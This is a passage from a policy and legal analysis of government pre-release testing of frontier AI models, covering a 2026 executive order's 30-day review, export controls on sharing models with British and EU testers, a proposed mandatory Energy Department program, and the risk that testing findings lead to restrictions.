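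The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce brings together national security experts from across government, according to NIST. Sharing a model's answer among cleared federal employees does not create an export problem, but more agencies then learn what the model can do.

NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but not liability. General law gives developers' secrets some protection. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's trade secrets without authority, and agencies can withhold confidential commercial information from people who request public records, but neither rule stops an agency from acting on what it learns.

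### The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route into government testing on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

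Under the order, the 30-day review comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before a public launch, though many accounts describe it as a review before public release. If the government treated the nonprofit as a trusted partner, the nonprofit's three-week test might have to wait until the review ended, and together they could take more than seven weeks. The order does not bar a developer from commissioning outside tests during the review.

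The order gives a participating developer little legal protection. This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licensing system, but agencies keep their existing powers, including BIS's power to restrict exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer that completed the review could not use the order as a defense against an export penalty or the clinic's lawsuit. Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That section has no exception for testers, although the hacking statutes' intent requirements still protect them from prosecution over an accident.

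The order allows conditions on confidentiality, security and "use". A developer could ask that reviewers not pass its test results to BIS for enforcement. It is unclear whether any developer has obtained such a condition, because the White House has not published the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials announced in early August that they had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the questions it left open.

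The framework is known only through people briefed on it, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. The logs could help a developer prove who had read a controlled answer, but the limits on employee access could slow the engineers who repair the model.

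Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. Such a model would normally have its safeguards on, so a reviewer might learn more about the finished product than about the underlying model's full abilities. The reports do not specify whether companies must also supply a version without safeguards. CAISI already receives such versions under its own agreements, so the two programs may overlap without replacing each other.

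### Why British and EU hosts are foreign recipients

Giving a model to an allied government has a different effect from giving it to CAISI, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person includes foreign governments, their agencies and international organizations. AISI is therefore a foreign recipient even when it tests an American model at the developer's request, and so is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

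Not every test needs a license. Britain and Greece both belong to the Australia Group, so most information about natural pathogens can go to either country without a license. BIS also has a license exception for cybersecurity tools, which generally covers government users in both countries. It does not apply if the sender knows someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The exception for cooperating governments fits AISI better than ENISA, because BIS wrote it mainly for agencies of national governments, and ENISA is an EU agency.

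ENISA's access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows that practical terms can take longer to settle than licenses. After Anthropic offered the model, it and ENISA had to agree on "secure access" arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that testing began about three months after the company granted access. By September 10, ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

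The EU can demand access to a model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that, before the EU's new enforcement powers began in August 2026, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office would use them to get access to Mythos "if needed". But an EU demand does not authorize an export under US law. If BIS had sent the developer a letter like the one of June 2026, the developer would need a US license before it could comply with the demand.

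AISI's access depends on developers' cooperation. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, including versions not available to the public (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Since then, Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Testers who get access to a model only after its release can still find problems, but they can't influence the safeguards it launches with.

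The US framework is unpublished, and Axios's sources could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If AISI does qualify, the order's wording suggests that the US government would see a covered model up to 30 days before AISI. If the framework discourages developers from sharing models with foreign governments, AISI could lose access even without an export order.

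### A mandatory program at the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make government testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it has not become law. As introduced, it would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Those who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

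The department is a logical host for weapons-related tests of AI models because it already has cleared scientists, secure computers and authority over Restricted Data. The bill calls for classified testing and for attacks on the models by teams with the skills of sophisticated criminals. It also provides for independent outside assessments where feasible, so a team like the nonprofit's could work inside the program.

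Compulsory testing would settle a few legal questions. A developer that gave its weights to the department inside the United States would not be exporting them, and it could hardly be blamed for obeying the statute. If foreign spies later stole the weights from a government computer, that would not be an export by the developer either. But the bill as introduced does not give developers or private assessors immunity from lawsuits, and it has no license exception for foreign experts.

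The bill also leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. It would penalize a company for refusing to take part, not for a bad result. The department could therefore find that a model helps novices make a toxin and still have no power under the bill to stop its release.

### Delay, secrecy and missing experts

An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House shortened it to 30 days before the president signed. That was less than some in the industry had expected, PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full 30 days. For a test with only US officials,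 a month may be no slower than waiting for an export license. The review could add a delay for the example team, because its foreign testers would still need licenses afterward.

Secrecy is a more serious drawback. Answers to weapons questions have to stay secret, but the White House is also withholding the rules for deciding which models to test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Secret standards are also of little use in court, because a developer that passed a classified test may not be able to show a jury what the test was.

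The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

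This would make errors easier to find, but the assessors would still depend on the government for funding and would have to work with classified standards. They would also be contractors, so their foreign staff would face the usual limits. Classifying a test can also exclude useful experts. In the example, four of the nonprofit's five members would normally be ineligible for clearance, including the South African, even if she were the best judge of whether a protocol would work. Agencies can exclude fewer people by classifying only the parts of a test that need it and running the rest in an ordinary secure room.

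### Can the host use what it learns against the developer?

A private tester that finds a dangerous ability can report it, but a government can also restrict the model. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new models and worked with them to reduce the risks before the June 2026 export order. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, and the secretary who directs CAISI's work with industry also signed the order.

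OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government later that month. At officials' request, it first released the model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because developers had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

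The threat is real, but these events do not show that taking part in a government test exposes a company to an export order. The finding that reportedly led to the Anthropic order came from Amazon's researchers, not from the preview, although the head of BIS later said the government had relied on its own evaluation. BIS could have restricted the models even if Anthropic had shown the government nothing. HSF Kramer concludes from the episode that cooperation may resolve a restriction faster than a lawsuit. A developer that refuses a test may also lose the chance to explain or fix a problem before officials act.

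Congress or the Commerce Department could reduce the conflict by barring CAISI from passing test results to BIS for penalties, with an exception for imminent danger. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports to punish them, except over accidents and crimes.

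The aviation approach would work less well for frontier AI developers than for pilots. Removing a company's name does little to hide its identity when only a few developers could have built the model. The exception for imminent danger would cover many findings that developers most fear sharing. But the rule could protect a developer from a penalty for an accidental export that CAISI discovered during a test, such as a controlled reply shown to the South African a week before her license arrived.
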